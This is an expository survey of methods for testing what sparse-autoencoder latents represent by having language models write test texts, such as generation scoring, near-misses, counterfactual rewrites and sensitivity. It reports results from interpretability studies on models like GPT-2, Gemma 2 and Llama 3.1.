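# Testing what a sparse-autoencoder latent represents with texts written by a language model

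## What a latent hypothesis claims and why tests are generated

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to split a language model's internal activity into parts a person can interpret. These parts are its latents, which many papers call features. Each latent has an activation, a number that is zero on most text and positive on the rest. Latents come without labels, so a second language model usually reads a few dozen texts that activate a given latent and describes what they have in common, for example "mentions of court rulings". The description may be wrong. One way to test it is to have a language model write new texts, run them through the model under study, and check whether the latent activates on the texts that fit the description and stays at zero on the others.

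### From internal activity to an explanation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, the vector x. Single entries in that list, the neurons, tend to respond to several unrelated things, which is the problem sparse autoencoders address, as Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, explain. In a simplified version of the notation that Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, uses, the whole device fits on one line:

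z = σ(Wx + b),  x̂ = Vz + c

The encoder multiplies x by a table of learned weights W, adds an offset b, and applies a function σ that sets low values to zero. The result, z, is the list of latent activations, which is much longer than x. The decoder uses a second table V and offset c to approximate the original vector as x̂. Training shrinks the gap between x and x̂ while penalising activity in z, so the network learns to rebuild each vector from only a few latents. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* that sparse autoencoders typically have 16,384 to 262,144 latents, of which fewer than 1% are above zero on any one input.

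Nobody can interpret that many latents by hand. The usual automated pipeline has three steps, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe one version in full in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the subject model (the model being studied) and recorded where each latent activated. For each latent, they then showed the open model Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description. The model that writes the description is called the interpreter, and the description is called the explanation, or hypothesis. Generating the explanations costs about $200 per million latents. Many pipelines show the interpreter mainly the passages with the strongest activations.

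The last step scores the explanation on passages that the interpreter has not seen. In the oldest method, simulation, another language model reads the explanation and predicts the latent's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Detection takes less compute because the model only judges whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent. The widely used benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) scores each explanation by a form of detection on 14 passages: ten random ones, two with top activations, and two drawn with a probability that grows with the activation.

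### A claim with two sides

Suppose the passages that activate a latent most strongly are all emails from unhappy customers, and the interpreter writes "a customer asks for a refund". This may summarize those emails well, but as a hypothesis about the latent it also has to cover texts that nobody has looked at yet. It then makes two claims, that the latent activates on all texts in which a customer asks for a refund and that it activates only on those.

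Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) formalize this "all and only" reading in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. An explanation E picks out a set of texts, and the claim is that for every test text q, the activation a(q) is above zero if and only if q belongs to that set. If the relevant phrase spans several tokens, a(q) is the highest activation among them. The definition was written for neurons but applies unchanged to latents. Huang and colleagues acknowledge two problems with it. The set is infinite, so any test covers only a finite sample. The set's boundary can also be vague. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2003, and an explanation often needs further clarification before anyone can test it.

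A two-sided hypothesis can fail in two ways. The latent can stay at zero on a text that matches the hypothesis (an unexpected silence), or it can activate on a text that doesn't match (an unexpected activation). The corresponding rates are the hit rate, which is the share of matching texts on which the latent activates, and coverage, which is the share of the latent's activations in natural text that the hypothesis describes.

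The research group EleutherAI gave an example in 2024 that shows the difference between the two rates. A latent activates on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It covers every activation, but its hit rate is low because the latent doesn't activate on most sentences containing "stop". The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" has a high hit rate but is too narrow, since it leaves out every "won't stop".

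Anyone who can write matching texts can estimate a hit rate on those texts, but measuring coverage requires a corpus because coverage refers to natural text. A single invented sentence can disprove the claim that a latent fires only on matching text, but it doesn't show how often such exceptions occur in ordinary writing.

Perfect hypotheses are rare. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the neuron explanations with the highest simulation scores and found an average hit rate of 0.64 and an average coverage of 0.50.

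They did not use those words, and the literature has no settled terms. Huang and colleagues treat the explanation as a predictor of the neuron, so a "Type I error" occurs when the explanation predicts activity but the neuron stays silent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, treat the latent as a detector of reasoning, so their "false positive" is a text without reasoning on which the latent activates. The two terms are synonyms in ordinary statistics, but here they name opposite failures. "Precision" and "recall" would also trade places if one adopted Ma and colleagues' view. "Sensitivity" is used in two ways as well. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use it for a property of the latent, the chance that it activates on texts similar to its known activating examples, while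 Paulo and colleagues use it for a property of the explanation.

| Term used here | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | "precision" (Huang and colleagues, EleutherAI); close to "sensitivity" in Tian and colleagues |
| Coverage | "recall" (Huang and colleagues, EleutherAI); "sensitivity" in Paulo and colleagues |
| Unexpected silence | "Type I error" (Huang and colleagues); "false negative" (Ma and colleagues) |
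| Unexpected activation | "Type II error" (Huang and colleagues); "false positive" (Ma and colleagues) |

### What corpus passages leave out

The standard pipeline draws its evidence from a corpus, mostly from passages that strongly activate the latent and passages picked at random, and both kinds leave gaps in that evidence.

The pipeline selects top passages for their strong activations, so they include no text on which the latent is inactive. Tian and colleagues point out that they therefore show what a latent does but not what it fails to do. If a latent activates strongly on a thousand refund emails, the interpreter sees the same 40 passages whether or not the latent is inactive on ten thousand others. Top passages also tend to be more alike than the rest. For one latent, Paulo and colleagues got the explanation "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or shields, from its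 top activations. Passages sampled from the whole range of activations showed that the latent also activated on "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The wider explanation reached 0.93 accuracy in detection, against 0.74 for the narrow one. For another latent, however, sampling from the whole range produced a confused explanation about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, close to guessing, while the top passages had led to a clear explanation about food that scored 0.89.

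People can also find a theme in most sets of top passages. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment in which annotators looked for patterns in the top passages of 25 single coordinates of a model's activity and found one in 80% of the sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, which nobody had reason to think meaningful, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. A theme in the top passages is therefore weak evidence that the latent tracks that theme.

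Random passages have the opposite weakness, since almost none of them are borderline cases for the hypothesis. Paulo and colleagues note that most latents activate in less than 0.1% of the corpus, so a random inactive passage is probably about something unrelated. A scorer can reject a recipe or a football report under "a customer asks for a refund", "the word 'refund'" or "complaints about online shops", so such passages cannot be used to distinguish these hypotheses.

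Huang and colleagues calculate how large the gap can be. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron activates only on "2000", so half of what the explanation claims is false. The simulation score they examined used ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so only the random five could contain "2001". If a fraction p of passages in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the random five does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p when p is small. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test has about a 0.5% chance of including a case that could expose the error. If one writes the test texts from the explanation instead, about half of them will mention 2001.

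Scores based on corpus passages inherit these problems. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports on a latent in the small model Pythia-160M for which five separate draws from the same corpus led to near-identical explanations, all about algebraic equations, yet their simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a different fault in stored fuzzing tests for 500 latents on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts latents and their explanations. The site crops activating passages around the token with the strongest activation, so that token is in the middle 91.3% of the time. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the explanation, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and on inactive passages) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the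 explanation. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, and under a more cautious reconstruction the rule's score falls to 0.880. Chen found little evidence that the language models used this shortcut, but it is still a weakness in the test items, because a good score on them does not require a good explanation.

Researchers can also look for harder test passages within the corpus. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) ranked passages that did not activate the latent by their similarity in meaning to those that did, and tested explanations on the closest ones, which is strictly harder than testing on random passages. This improves the test and keeps the text natural. But a search can only return what the corpus contains, and a corpus will rarely contain two emails that are identical except that one asks for a refund and the other for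 a new kettle.

### Three kinds of generated text

A generator, the language model that writes the test texts, can produce those cases on request. The invented latent might really track the word "refund", regardless of who uses it or why. The interpreter could not have inferred this, because every email it was given contained both the word and the request.

A generator first writes texts that match the hypothesis and should therefore activate the latent. Each text is a candidate activating example until someone measures the latent's activation on it. If the hypothesis is that the latent represents refund requests, one text might be "Please put the £40 back on my card, the lamp never worked," which asks for a refund without using the word. If the latent stays at zero, the result is an unexpected silence. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, tested a latent whose published explanation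 was English contractions ending in "n't". Texts with "won't" and "don't" produced no activation, and the latent turned out to respond to "can't".

Near-misses resemble matching text but fall outside the hypothesis, so the latent should stay inactive on them. For the refund latent, a near-miss could be "The shop prints its refund policy on the back of every receipt." The latent activates on this sentence even though nobody in it asks for anything, so the "only" half of the claim fails. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) includes such texts in its tests as "hard negatives". For a latent that should respond to text in Portuguese, the hard negatives are English texts about Portuguese.

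Each of these two texts differs from the original emails in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. A counterfactual rewrite addresses this by changing one property of a passage and keeping the rest. For example, the latent activates on "The kettle arrived cracked and I would like a refund". Replacing "a refund" with "my money back" removes the activation, although the customer is still making the same request. If the original is instead rewritten so that the shop offers the refund unprompted, the latent still activates, although the customer no longer requests anything. Together, the two edits suggest that the latent responds to the word "refund" rather than to the request. Ma and colleagues similarly paraphrase passages of reasoning to see whether a supposed reasoning latent still activates when the wording changes.

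All three kinds have the advantage of relying less on a language model's judgment than the standard score does. Kim and colleagues describe automated interpretation as a self-referential loop, in which language models both write the explanations and judge them, with no known right answer to check against. With generated texts, the activation is measured on the subject model and doesn't depend on another model's judgment. A language model still chooses the texts and usually decides whether they match the hypothesis, so the loop is only partly broken.

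### Origins in 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the explain-and-score pipeline in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Their work already included tests written by a model. They found that scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to an explanation and then revised the explanation in light of the measured activations. They tried this because one of them, Leo Gao, had found a neuron for "don't stop" and noticed that the explanations were too broad.

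Later that year, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write sentences from each explanation to find ones that failed to activate the neuron, and searched a corpus for unexpected activations. EleutherAI applied the method to sparse autoencoders in July 2024 and called it generation scoring. A model writes ten texts from an explanation, and the score is the number that activate the latent. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations, the texts did not activate the latent. The group also suggested replacing activating words with synonyms, an early form of the counterfactual rewrite, and warned that language models are not good at writing text that almost contains a concept. In its "stop" example, a generator asked for sentences with "stop" might write "don't stop" every time. Each sentence would activate the latent, so the explanation would pass despite being too broad.

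## Writing texts that should activate the latent

Generation scoring tests the claim that a latent activates on all texts that fit its explanation. A language model that has read only the explanation writes texts to fit it, and the test checks whether they activate the latent. Near-misses and corpus searches are needed to test whether the latent activates only on such texts. Generation scoring takes little compute, but a failure can be hard to interpret, because either the explanation may be wrong or the model may have written texts that don't fit it.

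### From the explanation to a score

The procedure has four steps.

1. Give the generator the explanation, for example "a customer asks for a refund", and ask for a fixed number of varied texts that fit it. The generator does not see the passages that the interpreter saw.
2. Remove duplicates and any text that plainly doesn't fit.
3. Run each remaining text through the subject model up to the sparse autoencoder's layer, and use the encoder to compute the latent's activation on every token.
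4. Record the highest of these activations, and count the text as a hit if it exceeds a threshold T.

The score is the number of hits divided by the number of texts. When T is zero, this is the hit rate. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses ten sentences per explanation and a stricter threshold, half of the highest activation that Neuronpedia has stored for the latent. A sentence that activates the latent at 40% of that maximum counts as a failure, so the score can be lower than the hit rate but never higher. The stored maximum comes from a corpus sample, and generated text can exceed it. For one latent, the stored maximum was 80.6 and a generated sentence reached 135.5.

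Recording which token had the highest activation, as well as how high it was, can expose errors in an explanation. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that activates where the next word is likely to be about reputation. If the explanation is "words about reputation" and the generator writes "The scandal damaged the company's reputation," the latent could activate on "company's", just before "reputation". The sentence would count as a hit although the explanation gives the wrong position, and only the position of the activation would show the error.

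### What to ask the generator for

An explanation usually fits endlessly many texts, and the prompt determines which kinds the test samples. He and colleagues ask the generator for natural, grammatical English sentences of 15 to 30 words, returned in a machine-readable format. The sentences should vary in subject and phrasing, cover different aspects of the described pattern, and fit the description unambiguously. Asking for English sentences is odd for latents that activate on code, and He and colleagues explain some of these, including one for LaTeX package declarations and one for Java method signatures.

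In *FADE*, a set of automatic checks on explanations, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) give the generator more freedom. They ask for sequences that differ in style, tone, length and structure, and their sample output includes a sentence full of typing errors. They also use examples to show the generator how to read an explanation. It should write German for "German language" and Java for "start of a Java function". Without such examples, a generator might write English sentences about German, which would not activate a latent for German text.

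A harder choice is whether the texts should use the explanation's own words. He et al. have prompts of both kinds. In one, they tell the generator to embed the concept in a concrete scene instead of defining it. In another, for a more lenient test, they ask for literal examples that include words from the explanation and tell the generator not to generalize.

The result can depend on whether the prompt leads the generator to reuse the explanation's words. Han and colleagues examined a latent in the open model GPT-OSS-20B that Neuronpedia explained as mentions of terrestrial, land-based contexts such as habitats or planets. The latent turned out to respond to the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it. A generator that borrows words from the explanation will write "terrestrial" and activate the latent, while one that describes a fox's den in a wood probably won't activate it. Only the second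 kind of text exposes the error in the explanation. It makes sense to ask for both kinds and score them separately. If only the texts with the explanation's words activate the latent, the hypothesis should probably be about the words.

For explanations about particular words or phrases, Huang and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or short phrases that fit the explanation, then had it write a sentence around each one, with the phrase marked and not at the start. The list forces some variety, and the mark shows where the latent should activate. The list still needs to be checked for duplicates, since the one in their published sample contains "crucial" twice.

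A longer text supplies context that some latents need, but it also has more tokens on which the latent could activate for an unrelated reason. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) saw the benefit of context when they asked 24 AI experts to write activating phrases from explanations. One latent activated on days of the week in full sentences. Many participants who read only the category "days of the week" wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the latent slightly. Those who read "days of the week indicating specific events" wrote longer phrases and got larger activations. Some latents may need far more context than a sentence. Paulo and colleagues expect even their 32-token passages to be too short for latents that track something over a long text, and a prompt for 15 to 30 words has much the same limit.

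### An early test on neurons

In the fullest early study of this kind, Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's published explanations of 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They drew the neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the about 300,000 neurons for which OpenAI had published explanations.

In the corpus search for unexpected activations, Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each token sequence that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. They then checked these judgments and the generated sentences by hand. More than 95% of the sentences were valid, and they removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. Most mistakes involved explanations about spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because it processes text as tokens rather than letters, so they used a program to check matches for those explanations.

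The average F1 score was 0.56, with a hit rate of 0.64 and coverage of 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate (P) and coverage (R), 2PR / (P + R), so it is low whenever either is low. When Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, F1 fell to 0.00, which shows that the explanations contain information about their neurons. However, the simulation score did not predict which explanations were better, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. This may be partly because the simulation scores in the sample covered a narrow range, from 0.8 to 1.

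The neuron discussed earlier activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". If one corpus passage in a thousand contains "2001", a tester must draw about 700 passages at random to have an even chance of seeing it. If a generator instead writes 20 sentences, picking one of the two years at random for each, about ten will contain "2001" and fail to activate the neuron, so the measured hit rate will be close to the true value of 0.5. The chance that it never picks 2001 is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

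Real generators don't pick at random, and most explanations cover more than two cases. A language model asked for colors is likely to list red and blue long before magenta. Yet magenta mattered for one neuron with the explanation "color-related words", which activated in a sentence about shades of violet and pink but not on "magenta".

Texts sampled from an explanation also cannot reveal activations that the explanation leaves out. For example, a neuron explained as "four-digit years" activated in a sentence about revamping a website, which a generator asked for years would not write. The corpus search found such unexpected activations, most of which had no clear relation to the explanation. However, among 100 explanations with unexpected activations, Huang and colleagues found at least six where the neuron also activated on the opposite of the stated concept, such as "above" for an explanation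 about "below".

Sometimes the two halves of the test pointed to the same correction. One neuron's explanation was "days of the week", but in the generated sentences it did not activate on weekdays without "on" before them. In the corpus, it activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". Together, these results showed more clearly than either would have alone that the explanation had missed the preposition.

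Vague wording also affected the scores. More than 30% of the OpenAI explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether lasagne counts. Explanations of the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" similarly leave it unclear whether question marks count. A generator that interprets such an explanation broadly will produce more texts that fail to activate the latent than one that interprets it narrowly. Explanations about the form of words, such as spelling, are more concrete and had a hit rate of 0.78, against 0.62 for the rest.

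These figures are for single neurons in an old model, which GPT-4 explained in 2023. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to provide units with one meaning each, which should raise both rates. Later work on latents found that only one rate improved.

### Clarity, responsiveness and purity

Puri and colleagues compared neurons and latents from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their version of generation scoring is called clarity. It uses no threshold. Instead, it compares the activations on generated texts with those on natural sentences from the Pile, a large public collection of text:

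G = | 2 · (share of pairs with a_c > a_n) − 1 |

Each pair consists of one generated text, with activation a_c, and one natural sentence, with activation a_n. If every generated text activates the latent more strongly than every natural sentence, the share is 1 and G is 1. If the generated text has the higher activation in half of the pairs, G is 0. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that responds to a concept with negative activation still gets a positive score.

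The formula is harder to apply to latents because most texts tie at zero. Taken literally, it counts ties as losses, so a latent that never activated would get a perfect score of |0 − 1| = 1. But Boggust and colleagues describe the measure as a rescaled area under the ROC curve, a standard statistic that counts a tie as half a win. Suppose ties are counted this way, and a latent activates on a share h of the generated texts and on almost no natural sentences. The generated texts then win a share h of the pairs and tie the rest, which gives h + (1 − h)/2, and G works out to h. For a very sparse latent, clarity is therefore close to the hit rate.

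The other two measures use natural text only. Puri and colleagues draw 500 sentences for each latent, 50 with top activations and 450 from lower ranges, and a language model rates each one by whether the described concept is absent, partly present or clearly present. They drop the middle group. Responsiveness applies the formula for G to the remaining two, so it is high if sentences with the concept activate the latent more than sentences without it. Purity is the average precision:

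AP = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) · p_j

Here p_j is the share of sentences above the j-th activation threshold that contain the concept, and r_j is the share of sentences containing the concept that lie above that threshold. Purity falls when unrelated sentences also get high activations. Purity is the closest of the three to coverage, although the sample contains far more top activations than ordinary text would.

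A latent that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" shows how far clarity can diverge from responsiveness and purity. Its explanation was just "belt". Clarity was low because a generator given that explanation is more likely to write about leather belts or seat belts than to use the expression. Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural sentences that activate the latent contain the word "belt" and few of the others do, so a rater can separate the two groups even with a poor explanation. Both scores would have been lower if the corpus sample had contained many sentences about seat belts.

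Puri and colleagues found a whole cluster of latents like this one, with low clarity and moderate to high scores on the other two measures. The averages for layer 20 show the same pattern:

| What the explanations describe | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Latents, autoencoder with 16,384 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Latents, autoencoder with 65,536 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
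| The same 16,384, Neuronpedia's explanations | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| The same 65,536, Neuronpedia's explanations | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

In the first three rows, Puri and colleagues wrote the explanations with their own pipeline. The smaller autoencoder's latents have higher purity than the neurons, as one would hope from units with fewer meanings, but lower clarity. The larger autoencoder does worse than the smaller one on all three scores, especially clarity. Puri and colleagues suspect that a larger autoencoder splits concepts more finely, which makes each one harder to put into words. For example, "belt" might be an adequate explanation for a unit that covers every kind of belt, but it is a bad one for a latent that covers a single idiom.

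Clarity has one practical advantage, which is that nobody has to judge whether a natural sentence contains the concept. Those judgments are less reliable when the concept is only partly present. Ratings by GPT-4o mini, the rater, matched those of the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the sentences that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it, but on only 45% of the partial cases. But high clarity doesn't show whether a latent has other meanings. A latent that activates on every text about chess and also on half of all cooking recipes could get a perfect clarity score for the explanation "chess" if recipes are rare in the comparison text.

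### Explanations in a structured language

If vague wording lowers the hit rate, a stricter language might raise it. Boggust and colleagues designed one called semantic regexes, named after the regular expressions programmers use to search text. Its three basic elements are symbols, which match an exact string; lexemes, which match all forms of a word; and fields, which match anything in a category of meaning. Users can restrict an element to a context, put elements in sequence, or offer alternatives. For example, "a color word, in a political context" would match "Green" in "Green Party" but not "green" in "green apple".

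They had GPT-4o mini write explanations in this language and in ordinary English for 100 latents per layer in three sparse autoencoders, one for GPT-2 and two for Gemma 2 2B. The semantic regexes had an average clarity of 0.68, 0.57 and 0.47. English explanations from a pipeline similar to that of Paulo and colleagues scored 0.70, 0.59 and 0.45, which is practically the same given how widely individual latents vary. English explanations from the older OpenAI prompt scored 0.45, 0.34 and 0.25, so the choice of English prompt made a much bigger difference than the choice of language. The two English prompts differ in several ways, including how many passages they show the interpreter (20 in the newer one and 5 in the older) and how they present the activations. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

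Purity was lower for semantic regexes than for either kind of English explanation, at 0.66 on GPT-2 against 0.78 and 0.71. The regexes may be too narrow, which would hardly hurt clarity but would leave some activations undescribed. Or the rating model may misread them. Boggust and colleagues saw models make such mistakes after learning the regex language from a short description and a few examples.

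People had less trouble with semantic regexes. In the study with 24 experts, each latent had two accurate explanations, one a semantic regex and one in English. For each explanation they saw, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the latent and one near-miss. For 9 of 12 latents, the gap in activation between the best phrase and the near-miss was at least as large with the semantic regex as with the English explanation. One latent activates on times followed by "p.m.", and everyone who saw its semantic regex included "p.m." in their phrases. One participant who read an English version that mentioned "the 'p.m.' format" took it to mean any time in the evening and left the letters out. The latent's failure to activate on those phrases would have counted against a correct explanation.

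Short explanations can also mislead. One latent activates on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but its semantic regex was just the field "musician". A generator given that explanation could reasonably write about "a guitarist" instead of a famous musician.

### When the latent stays silent

A few texts that fail to activate a latent can reveal a lot about it. For example, one latent was explained as representing "n't" contractions, but it did not activate on "won't" or "don't". It belongs to a transcoder for layer 23 of Qwen3-4B. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input.

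Two zeros are enough to refute the claim that the latent activates on all such contractions, but they don't show what it represents instead. It might have represented inability, the verb "can", or one particular spelling. Further tests in the loop that Han and colleagues built showed that the latent activates on the "'t" that follows "can", even when the punctuation, line breaks or form of the apostrophe change. Their final explanation is that the latent detects the suffix in "can't", with "occasional spillover" to other places.

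As with the latent for "stop", the score depends on the mix of texts. The original explanation scores about 0.2 if two of ten generated sentences contain "can't" and 1.0 if all ten do.

He and colleagues report a similar case from Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 had explained a latent as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A generated sentence about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report fit that description well, but the latent's activation was zero. A sentence generated from another explanation, film titles with the word "Hates", activated the latent at 12.4, four times the stored maximum. GPT-5's explanation was true of "Hates", which is a third-person singular verb, but it covered the word's whole grammatical class, much as the other explanation had covered all contractions instead of just "can't".

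Such failures are common. The table gives the share of generated sentences that activated the latent above half of its stored maximum, for 300 latents in each layer. The first three columns of scores are for explanations from Neuronpedia, whose default explanations come from GPT-4o mini. The last column is for explanations from a model that He and colleagues trained for this task, using the activations on generated texts as the reward.

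| Subject model and layer | Default | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21% | 39% | 40% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 34% | 54% | 56% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16% | 19% | 19% | 27% |

An explanation's score on corpus passages is a poor guide to how often sentences generated from it activate the latent. Han and colleagues measured both for GPT-5's explanations of latents in four layers of each of three models. The correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out passages ranged from 0.52 to 0.70, while the share of generated sentences that passed the activation threshold ranged from 0.09 to 0.75. Each layer's figures are rough because they cover only ten latents, but the second range is much wider than the first.

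EleutherAI found that many explanations produced no activating text, but could not tell whether the generator was too weak or the explanations lacked some crucial context. The table helps with this question because He et al. used the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, for every evaluation, so only the explanations differ within a row. On Gemma 2 9B, better explanations more than doubled the score, so a large part of the failures with the default explanations must come from the explanations themselves. The remaining failures could come from the generator, or the latent may have no short description that works.

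One can test the simplest latents without a generator. EleutherAI looked for latents that respond to a single token regardless of context by placing a known activating token among 19 random ones and checking whether the latent still activated. In the early layers of GPT-2, a substantial share of latents did. If a latent activates on these random sequences but not on fluent sentences written from its explanation, the explanation probably omits the token.

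High scores also need checking. The sentence that reached an activation of 135.5 came from an explanation that named the programming language Dart, its core library, a particular file, a class called Zone and two other programming terms. The generator put all of them into that sentence, so the high activation does not show which terms are needed.

Selecting explanations by their activations may encourage lists of this kind. When He and colleagues had their model choose from ten candidate explanations per latent during training instead of two, more generated sentences passed the threshold, but the explanations became worse at describing the latent's effect on the model's output. They see a trade-off between maximum activation and breadth of meaning. One latent in Llama 3.1 8B was first explained as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the ten sentences generated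 from that explanation passed. After two rounds of training, the explanation covered the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, and whether they were cancelled or what became of them. All ten sentences passed, but a generator that follows this explanation is unlikely to write about ships in other navies.

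## Generating from example passages instead of an explanation

When a text written from an explanation fails to activate a latent, the explanation may be wrong, or the latent may respond unreliably to something the explanation describes correctly. He and colleagues tested the Dart latent, which Neuronpedia had explained as instructions for web development. Texts written from that explanation didn't activate the latent, but texts written from the Dart explanation did, so the first explanation was too broad. The comparison makes this case easy to settle, but usually nobody has a better explanation to compare.

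Tian and colleagues argue that this ambiguity matters more for latents than for neurons. A neuron is part of the subject model, so a mismatch counts against the explanation. A latent is learned in a separate training process and may itself be a poor approximation of what the model represents. They therefore leave out the explanation. They prompt the generator with passages that activate the latent, ask for similar ones, and measure the share of new texts that activate it, which they call the latent's sensitivity.

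### From 15 passages to ten new texts

Tian and colleagues search 2 million tokens of text for passages that activate each latent. They keep the ten passages with the highest activations and five more from a random draw that favors higher activations. They cut each passage to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side, then give the passages to the generator, GPT-4.1 mini, with the activating tokens marked. They instruct it to keep every trait that all the examples share, to vary the texts only in the ways that the examples vary, and to remember that an activation can depend only on earlier words. For a latent that activates on "resource" in writing about software, one example was a question about JavaScript's resource folder, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote a question about the resource directory of a Python web application.

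One query produces all ten texts, because separate queries gave less varied results. When Tian and colleagues also added an automated explanation to the prompt in preliminary experiments, the texts became less likely to activate the latent. After reading samples, they suspected that the explanations were too general. An informal check in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also suggests that explanations can be too general. Language models turned the explanations of some latents into search patterns. About half of the patterns matched their latents almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

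Running both kinds of generation on one latent can help locate a fault. Suppose that four of ten texts written from the explanation "a customer asks for a refund" activate the refund latent, and all ten texts modeled on the original emails do. The latent then responds reliably to texts like its examples, and the explanation is too broad. If only four texts in each set activate it, a better explanation may not help much. But high sensitivity doesn't support any particular explanation. The refund latent would score 1.0 even though it tracks a word, because the generator would copy that word from the emails.

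### Which latents the test leaves out

Tian and colleagues drop latents with fewer than 15 activating passages in the 2 million tokens. They also drop latents that fail to activate on more than 10% of their own shortened passages. A latent might depend on a word 50 tokens back, which the shortened passages leave out, so the generator can't reproduce it. Without the second filter, that latent would look insensitive only because its passages were shortened.

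The second filter excludes 35% of latents on average in the autoencoders published with SAEBench, which have about 4,000 to 65,000 latents each. In Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, it excludes 51% at a width of 65,000 latents and 79% at a width of 1 million. It also raises average sensitivity in the SAEBench autoencoders from 0.83 to 0.98. The results therefore describe fairly common latents that need little context, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this may favor simple ones.

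### Clear latents with low sensitivity

The most detailed analysis used a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 1 million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 latents drawn at random, 2,061 passed the filters. Most of these had high sensitivity, but scores ranged from 0 to 1.

Tian and colleagues compared sensitivity with SAEBench's interpretability score, which is based on detection. Among 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of these scored 0.2 or less. Ten texts give only a rough estimate for each latent, but chance doesn't explain the lowest scores. If a latent activated on 85% of such texts and the texts were independent, the probability of it activating on two or fewer of ten would be below one in 100,000.

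The correlation between sensitivity and the automated interpretability score was 0.24. Some latents had high sensitivity and a low interpretability score, but these looked interpretable on inspection, so Tian and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to noise in the automated score. A latent can also do well on detection while staying inactive on many texts that closely resemble its examples, because detection uses only known activating passages and random ones.

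### Whether the inactive texts really match

A low score counts against the latent only if the generated texts resemble its examples. Tian and colleagues checked for this resemblance with 102 texts, each shown next to activating passages for a latent with an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Annotators, who didn't know where each text came from, rated it as indistinguishable from the passages, closely related, weakly related or unrelated.

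Of the 102 texts, 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate the latent. Annotators rated 79% of these indistinguishable from the examples and only one unrelated. Another 24 were real activating passages, and 83% of those were rated indistinguishable. The remaining 16 were generated for other latents, and annotators rated all of them weakly related or unrelated. With only 24 real passages, the gap between 79% and 83% is too small to mean much. One of the annotators was an author, which makes the blinding important. Annotators could tell about 13 of the inactive texts apart from the examples, so the generator may be responsible for some of the failures.

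As a second check, Tian and colleagues looked for copying. If the generator repeated its examples, the latent would activate without being tested on anything new. They measured the longest run of tokens that two texts share up to the activating token, since later text can't affect the activation there.

| Pair of texts for the same latent | Share at least 2 tokens | Share at least 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
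| Two real examples | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| One real example, one generated text | 20.8% | 3.1% |
| Two generated texts | 27.9% | 4.3% |

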